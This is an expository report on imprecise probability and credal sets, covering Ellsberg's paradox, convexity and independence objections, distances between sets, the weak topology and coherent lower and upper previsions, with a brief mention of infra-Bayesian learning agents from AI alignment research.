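# Credal sets and imprecise probability: an alternative to exact Bayesian probabilities, and its relevance to AI alignment

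## Uncertainty with and without exact probabilities

Imprecise probability is a family of theories that represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, or by bounds on probabilities, rather than by the single exact distribution of standard Bayesian theory. The set is usually a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set of distributions. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use these models, mostly where evidence is scarce or conflicting. Since 2020, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have used credal sets as the hypotheses of a learning agent.

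A worry about false precision motivates imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with the question of how strongly someone should believe that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. A person who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why the answer isn't 0.7497. Imprecise theories take most of their formal tools from the exact theory, so this report explains the exact theory first.

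### Distributions, expectations and Bayes' rule

A probability distribution over finitely many outcomes assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and these numbers add up to 1. An event is a set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the numbers assigned to those outcomes.

*Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) gives a small example with a sample of eight people's blood groups and two treatments for a disease, each of which works better in some groups than in others. It uses the observed frequencies of the blood groups as the probability distribution.

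| Blood group | Probability | Effectiveness of treatment 1 | Effectiveness of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 2/8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| AB | 1/8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| O | 2/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The event "A or O" has probability 5/8. The expected value, or expectation, of a quantity f is its average over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

E(f) = Σ p(x) f(x), summed over all outcomes x.

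The expected effectiveness of treatment 1 is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1)/8 = 0.45. For treatment 2 it is slightly higher, at 0.4625, so a doctor who wants the highest expected effectiveness chooses treatment 2.

Now suppose the laboratory switches to a cheaper test that cannot tell group A from group B. Five of the eight people come back as "A or B", one as AB and two as O. The doctor can no longer work out either treatment's expected effectiveness, because she doesn't know the separate probabilities of A and B. She still knows that they add up to 5/8. If all five people belong to group A, treatment 1 has an expected effectiveness of 0.425 and treatment 2 of 0.4875. If all five belong to group B, the two figures are swapped. Her information therefore fits a set of distributions, and she can conclude from it that neither treatment has an expected effectiveness below 0.425, but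 not which one to prescribe.

The probabilities in the table come from counting. Bayesians also use probabilities as degrees of belief, so they can assign them to hypotheses for which nobody has counts. An agent's prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the agent sees evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is the old probability that H and E are both true, divided by the old probability of E.

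p(H given E) = p(H and E) / p(E)

An agent knows that an urn of 100 balls is either red-heavy (75 red, 25 black) or black-heavy (25 red, 75 black), and assigns each a prior probability of 1/2. Someone draws a ball at random, shows that it is red and puts it back. Before the draw, the probability that the urn was red-heavy and the ball would be red was 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The probability that the urn was black-heavy and the ball would be red was 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The probability of drawing a red ball was therefore 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. After seeing the red ball, the agent raises its probability that the urn is red-heavy from 1/2 to (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4. A second red ball raises it to 9/10.

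This calculation requires a prior. In the example, 1/2 was easy to accept, and a Bayesian would say that we can always find some number, even if it takes effort. The best-known challenge to that view also uses urns.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described the problem in 1961. One urn contains exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls, all red or black, in a proportion that nobody discloses. Someone draws one ball from each urn. There are four bets, each of which pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise:

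- Bet A: the ball from the known urn is red.
- Bet B: the ball from the known urn is black.
- Bet C: the ball from the unknown urn is red.
- Bet D: the ball from the unknown urn is black.

Most people are indifferent between A and B, and between C and D, as expected from the symmetry of the colours. But they prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one.

No prior can produce these values, as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves in a few lines. Suppose an agent assigns probability q to drawing red from an urn, and let the value of a bet be the highest price worth paying for it. A bet on red is then worth 100q dollars and a bet on black is worth 100(1 − q) dollars, so the two add up to 100 dollars whatever q is. This applies to A and B, and also to C and D. If A and B were each worth more than either C or D, then A and B together would be worth more than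 C and D together, which is impossible because both totals are 100 dollars. The proof does not assume that the agent treats red and black alike, or that q is the same for both urns.

Kosoy's version assumes that each additional dollar is worth the same, but dropping that assumption to allow for ordinary dislike of financial risk would not explain the pattern. All four bets have the same two possible payouts, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers $100 to nothing must rank them by their probability of winning. Such a person could not prefer both A to C and B to D, because the first preference means thinking red is more likely to come from the known urn than from the other urn, and the second means thinking it is less likely.

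Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) suggest an explanation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The subject has too little information about the unknown urn to form a prior, so she considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. Suppose the probability of red in the unknown urn may lie anywhere from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t, where 0 < t ≤ 1/2. The worst case for bet C is the lowest probability of red, so C is worth 100(1/2 − t). The worst case for bet D is the highest probability of red, so D is worth 100(1 − (1/2 + t)), which also equals 100(1/2 − t). With t = 0.1, both bets are worth $40. For the known urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/2, so A and B are worth $50 each.

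The values of C and D now add up to $80, but an agent that holds both bets receives $100 for certain, and the same method values the pair at $100. The $20 difference arises because each bet is valued separately under its own worst-case distribution, and the two distributions cannot both be right. Each bet hedges the other, so the pair is worth more than the two separate values added together, which can never happen under a single prior.

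Ellsberg also had a version with only one urn. In the encyclopedia's version, the urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single distribution fits both preferences, because with probabilities r, b and y, the first requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. A set of distributions can account for both if people compare bets by their worst-case probability of winning. In every distribution in the set, red has probability 1/3, while blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

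Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that these choices are "deliberate and orderly" and that no probabilities could account for them. The axioms, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, imply that a rational agent acts as if it had one exact distribution and maximised expected utility. Ellsberg wanted considered judgements rather than slips, so he offered the bets hypothetically to economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Savage himself violated his own axioms when Ellsberg gave him the bets. A minority preferred the unknown urn, which a worst-case rule cannot explain.

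Later experiments found the majority pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some in which it was rarer than the literature usually assumes. It also reports a rival explanation from the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009). People offered a bet in ordinary life have reason to suspect that the other side knows something, and they may carry that habit into the laboratory. This explanation challenges the proof's premise that the agent has one distribution for the unknown urn whichever bet is on offer. Someone who suspects that the seller stacks the urn against each bet could hold one exact distribution when offered C and another when offered D, and then the two values needn't add up to 100.

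Any t above 0 reproduces the pattern, so the interval can account for the choices but doesn't predict how strong the preferences behind them are.

Taken literally, the description of the unknown urn allows anything from 0 to 100 red balls, so t = 1/2 and both bets on the urn would be worth nothing.

### Knightian uncertainty and low confidence

The unknown urn is an example of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Under Knightian uncertainty, an agent has no grounds for assigning exact probabilities. This is easy to confuse with having a probability but not being very sure of it.

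The agent in the Bayes' rule example was in that milder position. Before the first draw it gave red a probability of exactly 1/2, the same as for Ellsberg's known urn. After one red ball, its probability for another red was 5/8, whereas for the known urn it would have stayed at 1/2 however many red balls came up. So a Bayesian can represent low confidence as a readiness to change its probability when evidence arrives, but low confidence can't lower the price it will pay for a single bet. Philosophers distinguish the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it points). The evidence about both of Ellsberg's urns is balanced, but there is far more of it about the known one, and the probability 1/2 reflects only the balance.

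A person might also have an exact degree of belief but be unable to say what it is. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing this case from beliefs that are themselves indeterminate, and the statistician Peter Walley similarly distinguished a correct but unknown probability from the absence of any determinate probability. The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out in 2007 that Ellsberg's bets help to tell the cases apart. If the subject had an exact belief that she couldn't state, one distribution in her set would represent it, and her choices would maximise expected value under that distribution. The proof above shows that no such distribution exists.

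The unknown urn contains a definite number of red balls, so in a physical sense there is a correct probability of drawing red. But the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible numbers. A Bayesian will answer that the symmetry between the colours is a sufficient basis, and for a single bet that answer is hard to dismiss.

### Where the idea came from

In 1921, Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, used intervals where exact values were unavailable. From the 1950s, the statistician I. J. Good treated probability theory as a check on whether a person's judgements are consistent, and allowed the judgements themselves to be vague. Cedric Smith proposed intervals of priors in 1961 and tried to derive them from the odds at which a person would bet.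 Levi, who coined the term "credal set", argued in the 1970s that a set of distributions can be a complete and rational state of belief.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) provided a foundation like the one Savage had given the exact theory. They listed conditions on an agent's preferences that hold if and only if the agent ranks its options by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its name and unified many of its models in a theory based on the prices at which someone would buy or sell a gamble.

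Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began in 2020, applied these sets to the theory of learning agents. It grew out of Kosoy's research programme on AI alignment, according to the essay sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, and its hypotheses are credal sets or generalisations of them. Ellsberg's subjects choose only once, but a learning agent acts repeatedly, and describing it takes three more terms.

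A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take after each possible history of actions and observations. One policy for a gambler facing a row of slot machines is to try each machine ten times, then stay with the one that has paid best.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after each history and action. In the simplest problem Kosoy considers, each slot machine pays out from its own fixed distribution, regardless of the past. In general, these probabilities may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

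A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and non-realizable if it is not. Statistical learning theorists sometimes use the term more narrowly. In *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, 2024), for example, realizability requires a model with zero expected risk, meaning one that makes no errors on average. The agent with the red-heavy and black-heavy hypotheses faces a non-realizable problem if its urn holds 50 balls of each colour. It can still apply Bayes' rule. Each red ball triples the odds in favour of the red-heavy urn and each black ball divides them by three, so whenever red is five draws ahead, the agent gives odds of 243 to 1 on a false hypothesis.

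## What makes a set of distributions a credal set

The range of probabilities from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t that described Ellsberg's unknown urn is a simple credal set. By definition, a credal set is closed and convex. Both conditions are geometric, so it helps to picture distributions as points.

One number determines a distribution over two outcomes. If a coin lands heads with probability a, it lands tails with probability 1 − a, so the possible distributions form a line segment from a = 0 (always tails) to a = 1 (always heads). With three outcomes, two of the probabilities determine the third, and the distributions fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one outcome, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An outcome is less probable at points closer to the side opposite its corner. Distributions over four outcomes fill a tetrahedron.

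A credal set over three outcomes is a region of the triangle and can have zero area. In Kosoy's example, each action leads to a credal set that is a straight line through the centre, and the line's angle depends on the action. The reward is 1 for the third outcome and 0 for the others. If the line is parallel to the side opposite the third corner, every distribution on it gives the third outcome probability 1/3, so the expected reward is always 1/3. If the line tilts, part of it lies closer to that side, where the third outcome is less likely, so the worst-case expected reward is lower.

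### Total-variation distance

To define a closed set, we need to know when two distributions are close. The total-variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all outcomes x.

Suppose one forecaster gives dry weather, rain and snow the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another gives them (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Their probabilities differ by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.4.

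*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines the same distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The two definitions agree because each distribution adds up to 1. P's surplus on the outcomes that are more probable under P than under Q must therefore equal its shortfall on the rest, so the surplus is half of the total difference. Together, these outcomes form an event with the largest possible gap, because removing one reduces the surplus and adding another cannot increase it. For the two forecasters, the whole surplus is on dry weather.

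Comparing outcomes one at a time gives the right distance when there are two or three outcomes, because either the surplus or the shortfall then falls on a single outcome. It can fail when there are four or more. For example, the distributions (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) differ by 1/2 on every outcome. But the event "one of the first two outcomes" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so the distance between them is 1, the largest possible.

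If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under P and Q also differ by at most the total-variation distance d(P, Q).

### Closed sets and convex sets

A limit point of a set is a distribution that other members of the set approach as closely as you like. A set is closed if it contains all its limit points. Consider the set of all coins whose probability of heads lies strictly between 0 and 1. It includes coins whose probability of heads is as close to 0 as you like, so the coin that never lands heads is a limit point. That coin isn't in the set, so the set is not closed. The sets of coins with probability of heads in [0, 1/4] and in [3/4, 1] include their endpoints and are closed, and so is their union.

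A mixture is a weighted average of distributions, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. You can sample from a mixture by picking one of the distributions with probability equal to its weight, then drawing an outcome from it. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The intervals of coin biases [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] are both convex, so both are credal sets. Their union is not convex, because an equal mixture of the coins with biases 1/4 and 3/4 is a fair coin, which is in neither interval.

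The interval [0, 1/4] would describe an urn of 100 balls of which at most 25 are red. Such an urn allows only 26 proportions of red balls, but the credal set also contains a distribution that gives red a probability of 0.105. That distribution is the equal mixture of the distributions for 10 and 11 red balls, and it would suit someone who thought those two numbers equally likely and ruled out the rest.

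The closed convex hull of a set is the smallest closed and convex set that contains it. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) equivalently describes the hull as the set of all probability-weighted averages of the original set's members, a description that applies to any closed set when there are finitely many outcomes. Replacing a set with its hull therefore amounts to admitting every prior over its members.

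A credal set must have at least one member. If it has only one, it is an ordinary exact distribution, as Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*.

### A weather forecast with four corners

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of rain tomorrow between 0.3 and 0.5, and the probability of snow at no more than 0.2. Otherwise the day will be dry. The probabilities of rain and snow determine the whole distribution, and the credal set has a corner wherever both are at one of their limits:

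| Rain | Snow | Corner (dry, rain, snow) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |

These four points form a parallelogram inside the triangle, and every other member of the set is a mixture of them. Mixing all four equally gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

The forecaster set no limits on dry weather, but her other limits imply that its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If she added that it was at most 0.8, the set would stay the same. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) calls bounds coherent if, for each bound, some member of the set reaches it. The bound of 0.8 fails this test, and she could tighten it to 0.7 without assuming anything new.

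Bounds on the probabilities of events don't always determine the set. Suppose she also judges rain to be at least twice as probable as snow. This cuts off the corner (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and creates two new ones, (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The set is now smaller and has five corners, but rain still ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, snow from 0 to 0.2 and dry weather from 0.3 to 0.7. Recording only those ranges would therefore omit her judgement about rain and snow.

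We can also build a credal set by including every distribution within a certain total-variation distance of a single distribution. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that this set also has finitely many corners, and that K(K − 1) points are enough to describe it when there are K outcomes. For a radius of 0.1 around (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), we find each corner by moving 0.1 of probability from one outcome to another. There are six ways to do this, so the set is a hexagon. Such sets suit contaminated data, because if a share r of the observations comes from an unrelated source, the distribution of the data is within distance r of the one we want to know about.

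### What closure and convexity are for

Closure ensures that a worst case exists. With finitely many outcomes, expected reward is a continuous function of the distribution, so it reaches a minimum on any closed set of distributions. Without closure, it may not. For example, suppose the set contains every distribution that gives a coin a probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. The expected value of a bet that pays $1 on heads can then be arbitrarily close to $0, but no distribution in the set makes it exactly $0, so there is no minimum.

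When a credal set has finitely many corners, the worst case is at one of them. Every other distribution in the set is a mixture of the corners, so its expected reward is an average of theirs and can't be below the lowest. Suppose a market stall earns 10 on a dry day, 4 on a rainy day and nothing in snow. Its expected earnings at the four corners of the forecaster's original set are 8.2, 6.2, 7 and 5, so the worst case is 5. For larger problems, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the worst case efficiently.

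Closure has a small drawback, since the added limit points can give an event probability zero even if every original member gave it a positive probability. For example, closing the set of coins that can land either way adds the coin that never lands heads, and Bayes' rule is undefined for that coin after heads is observed. In *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) define conditional probabilities on a credal set only where every member gives the evidence a positive probability.

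The usual argument for convexity is that it makes no difference to the worst case. Adding mixtures to a set can't reduce the lowest expected reward, because a mixture's expected reward is an average of those of the distributions it mixes. Adding limit points can't reduce it either, although some member may then attain a value that members previously only approached. Kosoy concludes that a set and its closed convex hull are "equivalent for all practical purposes", so we may as well work with the hull. This holds for agents that judge options by their lowest expected reward, but some other decision rules distinguish a set from its hull.

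In the exact theory, an agent's fair prices for all bets identify a single distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* points out that in the imprecise theory, several sets can produce the same highest buying prices, so we can't always learn an agent's set from its choices. Requiring the set to be closed and convex removes this ambiguity, because the lowest expected values of all quantities together determine exactly one such set.

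A second argument for convexity appeals to ignorance. If someone considers several distributions possible and has no view about which is more likely, it seems she should also consider their mixtures possible. I find this less convincing, because it depends on what "possible" means. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) describe a die whose maker has shifted a probability of 1/12 either from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 2, so the probabilities of 1 and 2 are either (3/12, 1/12) or (1/12, 3/12). An equal mixture of the two is a fair die, which the buyer knows she doesn't have. The mixture may still give sensible odds for a single roll. Kyburg and Pittarelli accept that any odds between the two extremes are reasonable for one bet, but object that over a long series of bets only one of the extremes will break even.

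### The independence objection

Another objection is that mixing destroys independence. Suppose a machine makes two coins with the same probability of heads, either 0.1 or 0.9. In either case, tosses of the two coins are independent. The table shows the probabilities for tossing each coin once.

| | Both heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
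| Bias 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Equal mixture | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The tosses are independent in the first two rows but not in the third, which is their mixture. In the mixture, each toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, so independence would require a probability of 0.25 for two heads, not 0.41. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that the second does too is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Any convex set that contains the first two rows must contain the third, so a convex set can't represent the judgement that the tosses are independent whatever the bias is.

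This difficulty is general, because two tosses are independent only if the probability of two heads times the probability of two tails equals the probability of heads then tails times the probability of tails then heads. This constraint multiplies unknown probabilities by one another, and the distributions that satisfy it form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. Limits on single probabilities and fixed conditional probabilities do not cause the difficulty, because they are linear constraints. For example, if the second coin lands heads with probability 0.6 whenever the first does, then the probability of two heads is 0.6 times the total probability of the outcomes in which the first coin lands heads.

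Kyburg and Pittarelli argue that an agent can lose money by ignoring this. Their agent believes that a coin's probability of heads is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. It takes the equal mixture of the distributions for 0.1 and 0.5, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17, and posts these as its odds. An opponent then sells the agent a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from it for $25.50 a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by the agent's odds. But if the true probability of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit in dollars is

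−250p² + 150p − 12.5.

This is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3.

Kyburg and Pittarelli are criticising Levi's view that an agent may act on any distribution in its convex set, and the example is a problem for that view. An agent that judges the two bets together by their worst case avoids the problem. Its credal set includes independent tosses with p = 0.3, under which the pair of bets loses $10 on average, so it turns them down. Even Levi's agent can't be led into bets that lose money on average at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, because the bets are fair under the mixture, and their expected value under the mixture is the average of their expected values at those two points.

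The dependence in the mixture need not be a mistake. A Bayesian who gives each bias a prior probability of 1/2 has exactly the probabilities in the third row of the table. For her, the first toss changes the probability of the second only because it is evidence about the bias they share, just as drawing a red ball from an urn with unknown contents makes the next more likely to be red. The mixture also still reflects that the coins are heavily biased. The probability of getting one head and one tail is 0.18 in all three rows, and in every other mixture of the first two. For two independent fair coins it would be 0.5, so that distribution isn't in the convex hull.

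This also answers much of the complaint about the die. If the outcomes are whole sequences of rolls, the long-run frequency of 1 is almost surely either 1/12 or 3/12 under every mixture of the two candidate distributions. We lose this information only if we mix the distributions for a single roll and then treat the rolls as independent.

Another reply is to define independence as a property of the whole set. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) explains that definitions which are equivalent for a single distribution can differ for convex sets. One definition requires the probabilities to factorise, as they do in the first two rows. Another requires that learning one result doesn't change what you believe about the other. Before the first toss, the convex hull of the two rows gives the second coin a probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, and the range stays the same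 if we condition every member on the first coin landing heads. The first toss is therefore irrelevant to the second toss under the latter definition, even though the two are dependent under most members of the set.

The appropriate definition depends on what the set represents. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) considers it excessive to require every distribution in the set to satisfy independence if the set only describes how someone would bet, because then the set and its convex hull shouldn't differ. The requirement is reasonable if the set lists candidates for one true distribution. The paper's definition of strong independence therefore allows convexity but doesn't require it.

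Kyburg and Pittarelli would keep sets of distributions but drop the convexity requirement. They suggest that this may be no harder to compute with, although linear programming can't handle constraints that multiply probabilities together. I think convexity is a harmless convenience for an agent that decides by worst cases. It is not harmless for a scientist who wants to record which physical probabilities are still possible, so she should keep the original set.

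### The distance between two credal sets

The Hausdorff distance extends a distance between distributions to a distance between credal sets. For sets A and B, we measure how far each member of A is from the nearest member of B and take the largest of these distances. We then do the same from B to A, and the Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results.

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the proportion of red balls in an urn, and then learns that at most a quarter are red. Its credal set shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 1/4]. Every member of the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the distance from the smaller set to the larger is 0. In the other direction, the distance is 3/4, because the distribution that makes red certain is that far from its nearest neighbour in [0, 1/4] and no other member of [0, 1] is further away. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two distances,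 3/4. Measuring only from the smaller set would have shown no difference between the sets.

For two outcomes, the Hausdorff distance between [a, b] and [c, d] is the larger of |a − c| and |b − d|. The distance between [0.3, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.8] is therefore 0.3. If each set has only one member, the Hausdorff distance equals the ordinary distance between the two distributions. Caprio and colleagues explain that the Hausdorff distance is at most ε exactly when every member of either set lies within ε of the other set. If the underlying distance is total variation and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the worst-case expected rewards of the two sets also differ by at most ε.

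The Hausdorff distance differs from the distance between the closest members of two sets, which is zero whenever the sets overlap. The closest members of [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] are 1/2 apart, while the Hausdorff distance is 3/4. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* proves that, for closed convex sets, the distance between the closest members is the largest guaranteed gap between the two sets' expected values for any one quantity. In this example, that gap is in the probability of heads, which is at most 1/4 in one set and at least 3/4 in the other.

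### Infinite histories and the weak topology

So far we have assumed a finite number of outcomes. For an agent that acts indefinitely, an outcome is an infinite history of actions and observations, and total variation is too strict. The problem is easier to see if we first let the outcome be a number from 0 to 1.

A point mass is a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single outcome. In the sequence of point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the outcomes approach 0, but the distributions never get closer to the point mass at 0 in total variation. The event "the outcome is exactly 0" has probability 0 under each of them and probability 1 under the point mass at 0, so the distance stays at 1. Any two point masses in the sequence are also at distance 1 from each other.

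This undermines the guarantee that the worst case exists. That guarantee requires a compact set, meaning one where every sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member. With finitely many outcomes, every closed set of distributions is compact. But the set of all distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 is not compact under total variation, because no subsequence of those point masses converges.

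The set of distributions on [0, 1] that give the outcome 0 no probability is convex, because mixing such distributions can't give 0 any probability. It is also closed in total variation distance, because a distribution that gives 0 a probability p > 0 is at least p away from every member and so can't be a limit of members. If the reward equals the outcome t, the point mass at 1/n has an expected reward of 1/n, so members can have expected rewards as close to zero as you like. But no member attains the worst case of zero, because that would require all the probability to be on 0.

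Mathematicians avoid this by using the weak topology, in which a sequence of distributions converges if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges. A continuous function has nearly the same value at 1/n as at 0 when n is large, so the point masses at 1/n do converge to the point mass at 0. Kosoy's thesis uses "closed" in this sense in its definition of credal sets. Caprio and colleagues note that if the space of outcomes is compact, as the interval [0, 1] is, then the set of all distributions on it is compact in the weak topology, and so is every weakly closed subset. A continuous reward therefore has a worst case in every such credal set. A discontinuous reward may not have one. If the reward is t for every positive t but 1 at 0, then over all distributions on [0, 1] the expected reward again gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

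The weak topology also makes some knowledge impossible to express. For example, a weakly closed credal set cannot record only that an outcome of exactly 0 is impossible. The weak closure of the set of distributions that give 0 no probability is the set of all distributions on [0, 1], because we can approximate any probability on 0 by placing it at 1/n instead. A weakly closed set that excludes every distribution with positive probability on 0 must therefore exclude other distributions too, such as the point masses at 1/n for all large n, because these converge to the point mass at 0. If the reward is continuous, an agent loses nothing by leaving this knowledge out.

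The choice of topology makes no difference for some infinite sets of outcomes. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) observes that the two notions of convergence coincide on a countable set of outcomes. This applies when the outcomes are separate items, like the whole numbers, and none is the limit of others. Compactness can still fail, since the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on have no convergent subsequence in either sense.

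The space of infinite histories is compact, like the interval, if there are finitely many actions and observations and we treat two histories as close when they first differ at a late step. Now suppose two policies choose the same actions for the first 100 steps and different ones afterwards, in an environment without any randomness. Each policy produces a single history with certainty, and the two histories differ, so their distributions are at total-variation distance 1. The distance would still be 1 if the policies agreed for a million steps. But suppose an agent gives each step's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, the two policies' total weighted rewards differ by less than 0.00003.

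An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set over histories to each policy, and proofs that a best policy exists rely on this set changing only slightly when the policy changes slightly. The example shows that this is false if we build the Hausdorff distance from total variation, but it is true if we use a distance that matches the weak topology, such as the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference in expected value over all functions whose values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes. For the point masses at 1/n and 0, it is 1/n.

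## Lower and upper expectations, and the case for exact numbers

The lower expectation of a quantity f is its smallest expected value over the distributions in a credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest:

L(f) = min E_P(f) and U(f) = max E_P(f), over all distributions P in the set.

Walley called these numbers lower and upper previsions. Take a ticket that pays 10 on a dry day, 2 on a rainy day and nothing in snow. The forecaster's credal set, with rain between 0.3 and 0.5 and snow at most 0.2, has four corners:

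| Corner (dry, rain, snow) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 7.6 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 6.0 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 4.0 |

The ticket's lower expectation is 4.0 and its upper expectation is 7.6. As with the market stall's earnings, we can find both by checking only the corners of the set. In the triangle of distributions, those that give the ticket the same expected value lie on a straight line, and changing that value shifts the line parallel to itself. As we lower or raise the value, the line last touches the set at a corner, or along an edge with a corner at each end.

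If d, r and s are the probabilities of dry weather, rain and snow, the problem is to minimise 10d + 2r subject to d + r + s = 1, 0.3 ≤ r ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.2 and d ≥ 0. This is a linear program, because the objective and constraints are all linear. It can be solved by hand: replacing d with 1 − r − s turns the objective into 10 − 8r − 10s, which is lowest when r and s are both at their upper limits. For larger problems, software can find the answer without listing the corners of the set. If a forecaster put separate limits on 20 kinds of bad weather, her set could have more than a million corners, but 40 limits would be enough to describe it.

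The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower expectations determine the upper ones, because U(f) = −L(−f). For example, someone who owes the ticket's payoff has a lower expectation of −7.6, so the ticket's upper expectation is 7.6.

### Buying and selling prices

Walley interpreted the lower and upper expectations as betting prices. An agent would buy f at any price below its lower expectation and sell it at any price above its upper expectation. The forecaster would buy the ticket for anything below 4.0 and sell one for anything above 7.6. At a price of 5 she would do neither. This interpretation assumes that each additional unit of money is worth the same to her, and it leaves open what she does at exactly 4.0 or 7.6.

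Prices that look reasonable separately can conflict. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. He can buy either or both of two prizes, whose value in euros depends on the colour of the ball:

| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Second prize | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |

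Suppose Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second. He spends 10,500 and receives 10,000 if the ball is green or red and 9,000 if it is black, so he loses money whichever ball he draws. Prices avoid sure loss if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

Jack now lowers his buying price for the second prize to 4,000 and decides not to sell it for less than 6,000. Nobody can make him lose for certain any more, but his prices are still not coherent. Coherence, which is stronger than avoiding sure loss, requires that no combination of bets the agent already accepts justifies a better price than the one stated. Jack already accepts buying the first prize for 5,000, which changes his wealth by +5,000, 0 or −5,000, depending on the colour. Selling the second prize for 5,000 would change it by +5,000, 0 or −4,000, which is at least as good whatever the colour, so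 he should accept that too. His selling price for the second prize should therefore be 5,000.

The same reasoning can be used to price new bets. A third prize pays 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Jack would already buy a one-fifth share of the second prize for 800, which changes his wealth by −800 for green, +200 for red or +1,000 for black. Buying the third prize for 2,800 would change it by −800, +200 or +1,200, which is at least as good in every case, so he should be willing to pay that much. No combination of his accepted bets justifies a higher price.

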